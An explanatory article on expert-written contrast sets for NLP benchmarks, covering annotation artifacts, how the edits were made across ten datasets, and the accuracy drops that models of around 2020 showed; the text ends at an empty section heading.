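# Expert-written contrast sets for NLP benchmarks and the accuracy drops they revealed

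## What is a contrast set, and what problem was it meant to solve?

A contrast set is a small group of test examples for a language-processing system. It consists of one example from an existing benchmark, called the pivot, and a few lightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different correct answer. A system that has learned the task should change its answer when the correct answer changes, but one that relies on an accidental pattern in the data will often keep giving the original answer.

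Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "contrast set" and built contrast sets for ten natural language processing (NLP) benchmarks in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (also circulated as *Evaluating NLP Models via Contrast Sets*). Strong models of the time scored 4.6 to 25.7 percentage points lower on the edited examples than on the originals.

### Scoring a model around 2020

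An NLP benchmark is a collection of inputs, each with a recorded correct answer called the gold label. *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020) described the procedure that had become standard. Researchers train a neural network to fill in blanks in a vast amount of text, then train it further on the benchmark's training examples and score it on test examples it has not seen. The training and test examples usually come from a single collection, which the benchmark's makers split at random. Statisticians call such a test set i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) because its examples come from the same process as the training examples.

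By this measure progress was fast. T5, a language model from Google, averaged 88.9% on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks on which untrained human annotators scored 89.8%. The model BERT had scored more than 20 points lower a few months earlier.

A random split can expose a model that has memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned a pattern peculiar to the collection, because the pattern appears in both the training and test sets. Linzen gives the example of the word "not". A crowd worker asked to contradict "the man is sleeping" can write "the man is not sleeping", and many workers do something similar. A model can then score well on the test set by treating "not" as a sign of contradiction, even though "the man is awake" entails "the man is not sleeping".

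### Sleeping, tv and cat

The best-documented case is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 550,000 sentence pairs. Gardner and colleagues used it to explain the problem, though it is not one of the ten benchmarks for which they wrote contrast sets. Natural language inference is the task of determining whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). To build SNLI, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each photo caption they were given.

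Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers' habits had made the answers predictable. Workers could quickly write a false sentence by using "sleeping", which contradicts nearly any activity a caption might describe. "Cat" was probably common because many of the photos showed dogs. Annotation artifacts are accidental patterns like these, which let a model predict the answer without the intended skill.

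Gardner and colleagues summarise the finding by saying that "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in entailment examples, in either the training set or the test set. Other counts support this, though a little less strongly. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) found that, in a portion of the training data, 84% of hypotheses with "sleeping" and 81% of those with "tv" were contradictions. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) put the share for "cat" at 84%, based on only 49 occurrences. For a word unrelated to the label, the share would be about one third. Entailment and neutral examples make up the rest, so at most 16 to 19% of the hypotheses with each word are entailments.

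No single word is enough to identify the label of many examples, and even "sleeping" occurs in only 3.2% of contradiction hypotheses. But a classifier can combine many weak clues. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. It couldn't perform any inference without the premises, so nearly all of that margin has to come from patterns in how people wrote the hypotheses.

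Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether full models used the same clues. They divided the test set into examples that their classifier got right and examples that it got wrong. The best of three strong models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, which is still well above guessing. The second group may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the clues, which would explain some of the difference, but the overall score of 86.5% clearly overstated the model's ability.

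### Why more data does not help

A person can easily write the kinds of examples that SNLI lacks. For instance, "A man naps on a bench" entails "A man is sleeping", but the collection process rarely produced such pairs. Gardner and colleagues call this kind of omission a systematic gap, meaning a kind of input that the process left out of both the training and test data. They list other sources of gaps, including the writing styles of small pools of annotators and the choice of texts to annotate. In DROP, a benchmark of questions that require counting and arithmetic over a paragraph, "2" is the most frequent answer to questions beginning "How many".

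A natural remedy would be to collect more examples. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, showed with a simple model why it fails. Take a task with two labels, positive and negative, and a word that in unbiased data would occur equally often with each. Suppose that whoever assembles the dataset rejects a negative example containing the word with probability r, and draws another. For every positive example with the word that enters the dataset, 1 − r negative ones enter on average. The share of positives among examples with the word is therefore

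p = 1 / (2 − r).

With no bias (r = 0), this probability is one half. With r = 0.5 it is two thirds, and with r = 1 the word determines the answer. The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset, so a larger sample only brings the observed share closer to the biased value. A test set from the same process has the same bias. The paper uses the rejection step to represent the outcome of human habits, not to explain how annotators think.

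Such a correlation is not always a fault. "Amazing" really does occur more often in favourable film reviews, so a program that only has to sort reviews benefits from using it. *Competency Problems* grants this, but argues that the correlation must be removed when the aim is to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. What counts as a gap therefore depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure, which is one reason Gardner and colleagues wanted a benchmark's own makers to write its contrast sets.

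Replacing crowd workers with language models has not removed the problem. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses reached 86 to 96% accuracy on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on the human-written original. In GPT-4's data, 91% of hypotheses containing the word "sleeping" were contradictions.

### The picture in two dimensions

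Gardner and colleagues explain their remedy with a drawing. In it, every possible input is a point on a plane, and each point has one of two correct labels. A decision boundary divides the plane by label. The task determines the true boundary, and a model learns its own.

In the first panel, the true boundary is complicated, and a model would need to learn its shape to fit data from all over the plane. In the second panel, the data has systematic gaps covering whole regions, so a much simpler boundary separates the remaining points. Since the training and test points come from the same gappy sample, the simple boundary scores well on both, and the score doesn't show that the boundary is wrong.

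Filling every gap would expose the error, but language varies in too many ways for that to be possible. The third panel shows an easier check, which places new points in a small ball around one test point, including some on the far side of the true boundary. Where the simple boundary doesn't follow a turn in the true one, it gives some of the new points the wrong label. Repeating this around many test points produces a new test set that checks the model's boundary near each of them.

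### Definitions

The formal version follows the drawing closely. Let x be the pivot, a test example with gold label y, and let d be a measure of distance between inputs. The local decision boundary around x is the set of all nearby inputs with their correct labels:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}.

Here a "boundary" is a set of labelled points instead of a line. This suits text, because one sentence can't be changed continuously into another. A contrast set is any sample of these points, usually one in which most of the labels y′ differ from the pivot's label y. A model is consistent on a contrast set if it predicts every member correctly, including the pivot. Its contrast consistency on a benchmark is the percentage of contrast sets on which it is consistent.

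The distance measure d is the weak point in the definition. Adding "not" to a sentence changes one word and can reverse the meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may change every word, so counting changed words is not an adequate measure. Gardner and colleagues relied instead on researchers who knew each benchmark well to decide which edits were small and which were worth making. These experts did not consult a model's answers, whereas makers of adversarial examples look for edits that change a model's answer but not the gold label. A wrong answer shows that the model's boundary is off near the pivot, but a full set of right answers does not show that the boundary is correct everywhere nearby, because the experts could sample only a few points.

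The paper's opening example comes from NLVR2, a benchmark in which a model sees two photographs and judges whether a sentence about them is true. According to the pivot sentence, one image shows "two similarly-colored and similarly-posed chow dogs" face to face, and the gold label is TRUE. Three edits alter the sentence:

- "chow dogs" becomes "cats", so the model has to recognise the animal;
- "two" becomes "three", so it has to count;
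- "similarly-colored and" becomes "differently-colored but", so it has to compare colours.

A fourth edit keeps the sentence but replaces a photograph. All four edited examples are FALSE. A model that relies only on the general scene, dogs facing each other, may answer TRUE every time and get only the pivot right. A model that always answers FALSE would get every edited example right, so consistency must also require a correct answer on the pivot. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32.

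### What counts as a right answer

The ten benchmarks require different kinds of answers, and Gardner and colleagues used only four metrics to score them. Each metric runs from 0 to 100, and a "point" means one percentage point.

| Score | What it measures | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Percentage of examples with the right label | NLVR2; IMDb (is a film review positive?); MATRES (which of two events came first?); PERSPECTRUM (does an argument support a claim?); BoolQ (yes/no questions) |
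| F1 | Overlap of words between the predicted and the gold answer | DROP; Quoref (questions that require working out whom a pronoun refers to) |
| Exact match | Percentage of answers that agree fully with the gold answer | ROPES (applying a stated cause and effect to a new situation); MC-TACO (plausible times and durations) |
| Attachment score | Percentage of words that a parser links to the right governing word | UD English (grammatical analysis), counting only the links that the edits changed |

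F1 gives partial credit. If the gold answer is "Tom Brady" and a model answers "Brady", the F1 is 67, because everything in the model's answer is correct but half of the gold answer is missing. Exact match would score it 0. To measure consistency, each answer has to be marked right or wrong, so for DROP, Quoref and ROPES the experimenters counted an answer as correct if its F1 was above 80.

### Earlier tests built on small differences

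The idea behind contrast sets is much older than NLP benchmarks. Linguists use minimal pairs, such as "pat" and "bat", to show that a difference in a single sound distinguishes words in a language. Gardner and colleagues trace the term "minimal pair" to Kenneth Pike's work on phonemics in the 1940s.

The best-known precursor in artificial intelligence is the Winograd schema. Terry Winograd published the original example in 1972, and Hector Levesque proposed a contest based on it in 2010, according to the timeline in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, gives the example "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The contestant has to decide what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it the suitcase. The two words appear in much the same contexts,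 so statistics about which words occur together should be of little help. A carelessly designed schema can still be solved with such statistics. In "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", the association between racecars and speed is enough to find the answer.

The contest showed each contestant only one sentence from each pair, and later researchers who used both sentences scored them separately. This lost much of the value of the pairing, as Elazar, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Back to Square One* (2021), a year after the contrast-set paper. When they gave credit only for getting both sentences of a pair right, the language model RoBERTa fell from 89.7% to 79.4% on the original schemas. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because chance also falls, from 50% to 25%. A more telling test cut each sentence down to a fragment such as "because it is too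 large", from which nobody could work out the answer. RoBERTa still scored 64.9% on single fragments, 15 points above chance, and 33.9% on pairs, 9 points above chance. Scoring by pairs therefore removed some, but not all, of the credit for shortcuts.

By 2020 researchers had also built many challenge sets, collections of difficult examples aimed at a particular weakness. Some of those for image captioning, machine translation and language modelling already relied on minimal edits. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge this history and say they took the consistency measure from earlier work, including an analysis of NLVR2. They claim novelty only for grouping the edits into sets around existing test examples, reading those sets as a check on the local decision boundary, and showing that one approach works across many tasks. Starting from existing examples saves labour and keeps the new test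 close to the models' training data. An independently written challenge set may differ from that data in topic, style and length all at once, which makes a low score harder to interpret.

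## How did the experts write the edits?

Gardner and colleagues followed the same general procedure for all ten benchmarks, but the work varied greatly between them. An editor working on film reviews might replace "sick" with "happy", while one working on grammar had to find a rare kind of sentence, rewrite part of it and redo its analysis. In most cases the editors were experts who had built the original dataset.

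### The procedure, step by step

1. The editors list the phenomena that the benchmark should test. For a grammar benchmark, the list might include phrases that could modify either of two words, and sentences in which it is unclear how much "and" joins together.
2. They sample pivots from the benchmark's test set.
3. They edit each pivot to target something on the list, usually in a way that changes the correct answer. They do not look at a model's answers while they do this.
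4. They work out the correct answer to the edited example and record it as the gold label.
5. A second person checks the result.

The experts kept the edits small so that any annotation artifacts in the original example would survive. If they had rewritten the whole example, the artifacts might have disappeared, and a wrong answer on the new version would tell us less about how the model answered the original.

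The check by a second person varied by benchmark. For BoolQ, one person wrote the questions and another verified them. For PERSPECTRUM, two people other than the editor judged the label of every edited example. For six more benchmarks, Gardner and colleagues report how long it took to "construct and validate" the edits but don't describe the validation. They mention no check for NLVR2 or for the grammar benchmark, where one person wrote all 150 edits. These checks matter because a model's correct answer is counted as an error if the edited example has the wrong gold label.

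The number of edits per pivot also varied. BoolQ averages nearly 5, NLVR2 about 2, and DROP, Quoref and MATRES between 1.5 and 2. The other five benchmarks have exactly one edit per pivot, so each of their contrast sets is just a pair of examples and tests the decision boundary near the pivot at a single new point.

Gardner and colleagues also advise editors to record the type of each edit as they write it, because categorizing a model's errors afterwards has its own pitfalls. The MATRES editors did this for every edit.

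### Who should edit, and when

The main reason for using experts was their knowledge of the dataset. Gardner and colleagues argue that a dataset's makers understand best which abilities it should test and which new examples still belong to the same task. That knowledge is hard to convey in instructions to a stranger. A lesser reason was that crowd workers had written much of the original data, and their habits had caused many of its gaps. The extra work is also small compared with building a dataset, so the makers can do it themselves.

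Dataset makers who write the edits themselves may again overlook kinds of input that they missed when designing the dataset. The list of phenomena from the first step therefore limits what the contrast sets can reveal, however carefully the editors work through it.

Editors also avoid using a model to choose their edits, because keeping the edits that a particular model gets wrong would bias the test set toward that model's weaknesses. A later model with different weaknesses might find the set easy without being any better at the task. Some earlier benchmarks, including DROP and Quoref, accepted this bias in exchange for harder questions by filtering out those that existing models could already answer. The one exception Gardner and colleagues allow is running a model on a handful of trial edits, before the real editing starts, to learn which phenomena deserve the effort.

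They would also like a contrast set to be released with its dataset. A better test that arrives after researchers have designed models around a benchmark and published their conclusions is too late to prevent mistaken ones. Writing the edits beforehand also makes the creators state in advance what a model must do to satisfy them. Editors who work later know how existing models behave, and that knowledge can influence their edits even if they never run a model.

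All ten contrast sets in the paper break this last rule because the benchmarks were already in use. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a late contrast set is still better than an i.i.d. test set alone. They also considered automatic editing, but thought that a program that could reliably change the correct answer would usually have to be able to do the task already.

### DROP: more steps, opposite meanings, different orders

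DROP consists of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, most of which describe American football games, census results or wars. Its makers wanted questions that combine several operations, such as picking out the relevant events, sorting them, counting them and doing arithmetic, but many of the crowd workers' questions need only one. When a question asks which of two events happened first, the paragraph usually mentions them in chronological order, so a model can choose the one mentioned first.

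The editors' most frequent change was to add reasoning steps. Questions about football often required several steps already, such as finding a team's first and last touchdowns and subtracting one distance from the other, but questions about censuses and wars seldom did. The editors lengthened the test questions using patterns that were common in the training questions. An unusual form of question therefore could not explain a model's failure, although an extra step can make a question harder for anyone.

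One football question in the test set is "How many yards longer was Tom Brady's first touchdown pass compared to his last?" The editor replaced "his last" with "Hatcher's shortest". A model now has to find a second player's touchdowns and pick the shortest before it can subtract.

Other edits inverted the meaning of part of the question, changing "shortest" to "longest" or "later" to "earlier". These edits change only one word, so a model that matches the question's general wording to the paragraph will tend to give its old answer. Some edits changed "How many countries" to "Which countries". The answer is then a list of names, so guessing "2", the most common number, would not work.

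The remaining edits dealt with the order of events, mainly in questions about wars. An editor could swap the two events in the question, swap them in the paragraph, or change their dates. In one paragraph, the Spanish regained Bahia in the spring of 1625 and repulsed the English at Cadiz that autumn. The question is which happened first, and the answer is Bahia. The editor moved the battle at Cadiz to "winter the year earlier" but left it second in the paragraph. A model that picks the event mentioned first will still answer Bahia, but the correct answer is now Cadiz. A model that relies on the real dates from its pretraining will also get it wrong, because the edited paragraph is no longer historically accurate.

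Gardner and colleagues sorted 100 of the DROP edits by type. They found that 38 added steps, 37 inverted a meaning and 25 changed an order.

### Parsing: what does "with" belong to?

The grammar benchmark, UD English, is the only one of the ten that tests a traditional linguistic analysis. It uses Universal Dependencies (UD), a scheme for marking which word in a sentence governs each of the others. Gardner and colleagues included parsing, the task of producing this analysis automatically, to show that their method was not limited to newer tasks such as question answering, where researchers had already documented many artifacts.

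The editor concentrated on a classic ambiguity called prepositional phrase attachment. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the last two words describe the eating, but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", they describe the spaghetti. The sentences are identical up to the final noun, so a reader has to know something about forks and meatballs to analyse them correctly.

One of the pivots is "They demanded talks with local US commanders". The commanders are the people to talk to, so in the UD analysis "with" depends on "commanders", which depends on "talks". The editor changed the sentence to "They demanded talks with great urgency". Now "with" depends on "urgency", which depends on "demanded" because it describes how they made the demand. To get both sentences right, a parser has to attach the phrase to the noun in the first and to the verb in the second, and only the words after "with" show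 which is correct.

Other pairs work the same way. In "I need to get a job at the earliest opportunity", the final phrase describes when the speaker needs to get a job. If it is replaced with "at House of Pies", the new phrase describes the job.

The editor changed the phrase's attachment from a verb to a noun in 75 pairs and from a noun to a verb in the other 75. A parser that always chose the noun would therefore get exactly one sentence right in every pair. Its contrast consistency would be zero, although its 50% accuracy on both the originals and the edited sentences might look like partial skill.

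Few sentences can be edited so that a prepositional phrase attaches to a verb instead of a noun, or the reverse. The editor searched four collections of grammatically analysed English sentences for phrases that might attach to either, and discarded those with prepositions that leave no real choice, such as "of". Even then, only a small fraction of the sentences were usable, because each needed a new noun phrase that sounded natural, required a different attachment and did not force changes elsewhere. The editor then redid the analysis of the altered part, including the parts of speech, other grammatical features and the labels on the links between words.

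This explains why the contrast set is small and covers only one ambiguity. Gardner and colleagues name several others that editors could treat the same way, including how many nouns an adjective describes, but these would take a lot of additional time.

### Four more benchmarks with passages

Quoref questions require a reader to work out whom a pronoun or description refers to. Most concern a single event, which makes it easy to find the right sentence and pick a name near it. The editors added a step to some questions. For example, they changed "Who hides their identity" to "What is the nationality of the person who hides their identity", so the model has to identify the person and then find their nationality. In other cases they changed the passage, either by inserting sentences between a name and the words that refer back to it or by replacing a name with a less common one.

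ROPES gives a model a background passage, usually from a science text, that describes a cause and its effect, and a second passage that describes a new situation to which the model must apply that relationship. One background passage explains that gibberellins are hormones that make plants grow. An editor changed it to say that they make plants stop growing, which reverses the answers to questions about plants that have more or less of the hormone. As with the altered dates in DROP, the edited statement is false, and a model has to follow the passage instead of what it may have learned about botany. The editors also swapped details between the things compared in a situation, added steps to it or rewrote the question.

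BoolQ did not fit the first step of the procedure well. Its yes/no questions were typed into Google by ordinary users, and each is paired with a Wikipedia paragraph that contains enough information to answer it. The questions were not designed to test particular abilities, so there was no natural list of phenomena. The editors instead made varied changes to adjectives, names and events. For example, the answer to "Did Deion Sanders ever win a world series?" is no. Changing "win" to "play in" makes the answer yes because, according to the paragraph, Sanders played in the 1992 World Series. BoolQ has almost five edited questions for each original, so it gives the most thorough check around each pivot, but it has only 70 pivots.

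MC-TACO tests common sense about time, including how long things last and how often they happen. The passage does not contain the answer, and the model has to judge which of several candidate answers are plausible. In one example, Tom is "a dissolute alcoholic", so "every other night" is a likely answer to how often he drinks. The editor gave Tom "very healthy habits" instead, which makes the same answer unlikely. The editors aimed to change the context while keeping the question dependent on the same knowledge of time. They also adjusted the candidate answers so that each question still had both plausible and implausible ones.

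### Photographs, film reviews and arguments

In NLVR2, the editors could change either the sentence or the photographs, as they did with the chow dogs. They also changed expressions of quantity, for instance turning "There is at least one dog" into "There is exactly one dog", which is false if the photographs show two. To change a picture, an editor searched the web for a freely licensed photograph that differed from the original in the relevant respect. If the sentence is "There are more dogs on the left than on the right", and the photographs show two dogs and one, a new right-hand photograph with two dogs makes it false. A photograph from the web will also differ in its background, lighting and the dogs themselves, so these edits are less precise than replacing a single word.

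IMDb's film reviews are long, and changing one word rarely reverses an opinion expressed over several sentences. To make one negative review positive, the editor changed the writer from "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused", and from feeling "quite sick by the end" to feeling "quite happy". The editor kept the remark that the film "got a bad review in the paper", which fits either opinion, so a model that only counts unfavourable words still counts some in the positive version. The editors also had to keep each review coherent and avoid contradicting the facts in it.

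In the part of PERSPECTRUM that the editors used, models classify an argument as supporting or opposing a debatable claim. The editors reversed the claim and left the argument unchanged. One argument is that school uniforms emphasise the social divisions they are supposed to remove. It opposes the claim that pupils should wear uniforms but supports the edited claim that schools should ban them. The editors looked for negations that required more than inserting "not". For example, they changed "Should we live in space?" to "Should we drop the ambition to live in space?"

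### Edits that keep the answer

The tenth benchmark, MATRES, tests whether a model can tell which of two events in a news article happened first. In 239 examples, its editors changed the tense of a verb, a conjunction such as "once" or "before", the order in which the text mentions the events, or several of these.

In one pivot, Collins "followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", so NASA picked her first. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of events. Changing the tense can also reverse the order. If a police chief said that 200 people "were watching" a volleyball game, they started watching before the chief spoke. Changing the verb to "would be watching" puts the watching afterwards.

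But an editor can also reorder the clauses without changing what happened: "Once Collins was picked as a NASA astronaut, she followed a normal progression". Collins is still picked before she follows the progression. In MATRES, 49% of the edits changed the order in which the events are mentioned. Some of these also changed the tense or conjunction, and the published figures don't separate the edits that kept the answer from those that reversed it.

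DROP and Quoref also have edits that leave the answer unchanged. Swapping the two events in a DROP question does not change which happened first, and inserting a sentence between a name and a pronoun does not change whom the pronoun refers to. Such edits can expose a shortcut just as well as edits that reverse the answer. For example, a model that always picks the event mentioned first will wrongly change its answer when the events are swapped.

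### How much work it took

Gardner and colleagues report total hours for most benchmarks and time per edit for three. The last column of the table puts these times on the same scale.

| Benchmark | Edited examples | People | Reported time | Minutes per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 947 | 3 | 16 hours | 1.0 |
| MC-TACO | 646 | 2 | 12 hours | 1.1 |
| NLVR2 | 983 | 5 | 30 seconds per sentence, 2 minutes per image | 0.5 to 2 |
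| BoolQ | 339 | 2 | 16 hours | 2.8 |
| Quoref | 700 | 4 | 35 hours | 3.0 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 217 | at least 3 | 3 minutes per example | 3.0 |
| MATRES | 401 | 2 | 25 hours | 3.7 |
| ROPES | 974 | 2 | 65 hours | 4.0 |
| IMDb | 588 | 3 | 70 hours | 7.1 |
| UD English | 150 | 1 | 10 to 15 minutes per example | 10 to 15 |

The IMDb figure includes 100 edited reviews from outside the test set, which do not count towards the published scores. The paper's appendix lists 983 edited examples for NLVR2 and its main results list 994, but the difference is too small to affect the estimate.

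Gardner and colleagues report an average of 1 to 3 minutes per example for most datasets, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Six of the ten benchmarks fit that range, a slim majority. IMDb took more than twice the upper limit, and parsing took three to five times as long. All ten benchmarks took roughly 300 hours in total, or about three minutes for each of almost 6,000 edited examples.

These figures assume that the hours are totals for the whole team, which the paper does not specify. "The annotators used approximately 35 hours" could also mean 35 hours each. On that reading, Quoref's four editors spent 12 minutes on each example and IMDb's three editors spent 21. Only five of the ten benchmarks would then fall within the summary's range of 1 to 3 minutes, so team totals fit the summary better. The longer times would still be modest compared with the effort of building a benchmark, but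 they would weaken the claim that about one person-week is enough for 1,000 examples.

### Experts and crowd workers on the same reviews

The case for expert editors rests mostly on argument, but IMDb allows a direct comparison between experts and crowd workers. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit film reviews at about the same time. They mainly wanted to create better training data, but their instructions were close to those for a contrast set. Workers had to make the opposite label correct, keep the review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Gardner and colleagues deliberately chose the same reviews and wrote their own edits.

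Kaushik and colleagues recruited workers in the United States who had completed at least 500 earlier tasks and had an approval rate above 97%. Two workers edited each review, for $0.65 per edit. In trials, an edit took them about five minutes. The experts took about seven, including checking. The researchers read every edited review over four weeks and rejected about 2%, mostly because the opinion had not changed or the text was spam. They then chose one acceptable edit of each review at random.

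BERT's accuracy fell nearly twice as far on the experts' edits as on the crowd workers' edits. Both teams tested the model with the same set-up and training data. The version that Kaushik and colleagues trained on 19,000 reviews scored 93.2% on the originals and 88.3% on the crowd workers' edits, a fall of 4.9 points. Gardner and colleagues obtained 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the experts' edits, a fall of 9.6 points. They nevertheless write that the evaluation results on the two sets of edits "were very similar", and they infer that crowd workers may be able to write contrast sets for tasks that are easy to explain.

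The two teams trained their models separately, and a gap of 4.1 points between the sets of edits amounts to only 20 of the 488 test reviews, so chance could account for part of it. A later experiment removes the first of these doubts. Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, tested a single BERT set-up on all three versions of the reviews:

| Experiment | Original reviews | Crowd edits | Expert edits |
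|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and colleagues | 93.2 | 88.3 | – |
| Gardner and colleagues | 93.8 | – | 84.2 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 90.2 | 91.7 | 86.3 |

Here the crowd workers' edits were no harder than the originals, and only the experts' edits lowered the score. The gap between the two sets of edits was 5.4 points, larger than the reported margins of 1.1 and 1.6 points on the two scores. A second BERT classifier in the same work gave the intended label to 85.7% of the crowd edits and 81.2% of the expert edits. These comparisons all use the same reviews, 243 negative and 245 positive by the count in *CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024), so they are not independent, but they all show that the expert edits are 4 to 5 points harder for BERT.

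The reason is less clear. The experts' edits altered the equivalent of 16% of a review's length on average, compared with 14% for the crowd workers, so smaller changes don't explain it. The experts may have chosen subtler wording, or their edits may have left more reviews whose opinion is open to dispute.

Two people editing the same review can produce quite different texts. Kaushik and colleagues compared where their two workers had replaced or inserted words, and found that both had changed only about a quarter of the places that either had changed. The overlap was 42% for reviews of up to 50 words and 16% for the longest reviews. A score on a contrast set therefore depends partly on who wrote the set, even when everyone follows the same instructions.

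Film reviews are also an easy case for crowd workers, since anyone can understand what it means to turn a bad review into a good one. It would be much harder to explain how to move a prepositional phrase from a noun to a verb and then correct the grammatical analysis, and we can infer little from the IMDb comparison about how well crowd workers would do this.

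## How far did scores fall, and which tasks fell most?

Scores fell on all ten benchmarks when Gardner and colleagues tested models on edited versions of the original test examples. The drops ranged from 4.6 points on PERSPECTRUM to 25.7 points on DROP. For each benchmark, they took a model whose performance was at or near the best of the time, trained it on the original training data and tested it on both the original and edited examples.

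| Benchmark | Edited examples | Sets | Model | Metric | Original score | Edited score | Drop | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 947 | 623 | MTMSN | F1 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 25.7 | 39.0 |
| MC-TACO | 646 | 646 | RoBERTa | Exact match | 38.0 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 |
| UD English | 150 | 150 | Biaffine parser | Attachment score | 64.7 | 46.0 | 18.7 | 17.3 |
| NLVR2 | 994 | 479 | LXMERT | Accuracy | 76.4 | 61.1 | 15.3 | 30.1 |
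| ROPES | 974 | 974 | RoBERTa | Exact match | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| Quoref | 700 | 415 | XLNet-QA | F1 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 | 29.9 |
| BoolQ | 339 | 70 | RoBERTa | Accuracy | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 | 59.0 |
| MATRES | 401 | 239 | CogCompTime 2.0 | Accuracy | 73.2 | 63.3 | 9.9 | 40.6 |
| IMDb | 488 | 488 | BERT | Accuracy | 93.8 | 84.2 | 9.6 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 217 | 217 | RoBERTa | Accuracy | 90.3 | 85.7 | 4.6 | 78.8 |

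Unlike consistency, the edited score leaves out the pivots. The mean drop is 15.3 points and the median about 15.2. Six of the ten drops are between 10 and 25 points, including four between 15.0 and 15.3. The differences among these four are much smaller than the sampling error, so ranking them is not meaningful.

The mismatch between 994 and 983 edited NLVR2 examples hardly matters either, because removing 11 examples could change the edited score by at most 0.7 points.

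Most of the models were transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and were pretrained on text and then trained further (fine-tuned) on a single benchmark. They included BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and MTMSN, which adds components for counting and arithmetic to BERT. LXMERT also takes images as input. In *LXMERT*, Tan and Bansal (2019) report pretraining it on 9.18 million image-sentence pairs, which took ten days on four graphics cards.

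Two of the systems had older designs. For MATRES, *An Improved Neural Baseline for Temporal Relation Extraction* (Ning, Subramanian and Roth, 2019) used an LSTM, which processes a sentence one word at a time, and added a component trained on the usual order of events, such as an explosion before a death. The parser took its word representations from ELMo, a pretrained network that preceded BERT. Much larger models have since replaced all ten systems, so these scores show how the field performed around 2020 and don't indicate how current models would do.

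### Four ways to rank the drops

Gardner and colleagues warn that the rows are "not directly comparable", because the datasets differ in size, the models in architecture and the contrast sets in design. The metrics differ too. Even without these differences, which task fell most would depend on how one measures the drop.

Suppose a model scores s on the original examples and t on the edited ones. Its score falls by s − t points, which is (s − t) / s of the original score, and its errors grow by a factor of (100 − t) / (100 − s). The table gives these three figures along with consistency.

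| Benchmark | Points lost | Share of score lost | Growth in errors | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 25.7 | 32% | 2.3 times | 39.0 |
| MC-TACO | 24.0 | 63% | 1.4 times | 8.0 |
| UD English | 18.7 | 29% | 1.5 times | 17.3 |
| NLVR2 | 15.3 | 20% | 1.6 times | 30.1 |
| ROPES | 15.2 | 32% | 1.3 times | 17.6 |
| Quoref | 15.1 | 21% | 1.5 times | 29.9 |
| BoolQ | 15.0 | 17% | 2.1 times | 59.0 |
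| MATRES | 9.9 | 14% | 1.4 times | 40.6 |
| IMDb | 9.6 | 10% | 2.5 times | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 4.6 | 5% | 1.5 times | 78.8 |

DROP scores fell the most in points, which is the most useful measure for someone who wants to know how much to subtract from a published benchmark score. The paper's abstract gives the largest drop as "up to 25%", which refers to points. Relative to the original score, the drop on DROP was 32%.

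The model tested on MC-TACO lost by far the largest share of its score, falling from 38.0 to 14.0, a relative drop of 63%. Relative drops help in judging how much of an ability survives the edits, especially when the initial score was modest.

IMDb ranks ninth out of ten datasets in points lost, but its error rate grew by the largest factor. BERT misjudged 6.2% of the original reviews and 15.8% of the edited ones, about 2.5 times the rate. That increase matters more than the 9.6-point drop to anyone who has to deal with a classifier's mistakes. For DROP and Quoref, the error rate in this comparison is 100 minus the F1 score, so partly correct answers count as partial errors.

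MC-TACO also has the lowest consistency, 8.0, followed by parsing at 17.3 and ROPES at 17.6. Consistency is how often a model gets a pivot and all its edits right, so it is the closest of the four measures to what contrast sets were designed to measure.

The starting score limits both how many points a model can lose and how much its errors can grow. A model that starts at 38.0 can lose at most 38 points, and its errors can grow by a factor of at most 1.6, even if it gets every edited example wrong. For a model that starts at 93.8, errors can grow by a factor of up to 16. Error growth therefore tends to be largest on benchmarks with high original scores, while the share of the score lost tends to be largest on those with low ones. For example, scores on BoolQ and ROPES both fell by about 15 points. Errors doubled on BoolQ and grew by less than a third on ROPES, but the model lost only a sixth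 of its score on BoolQ, compared with a third on ROPES.

Some tasks rank similarly on several measures. DROP is first or second on all three measures that compare the original and contrast-set scores (points lost, share of the score lost, and growth in errors). PERSPECTRUM has the smallest loss in both points and share, and the highest consistency. IMDb's rank varies most, from first in growth in errors to ninth in both points and share lost.

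### Strict scoring and guesswork

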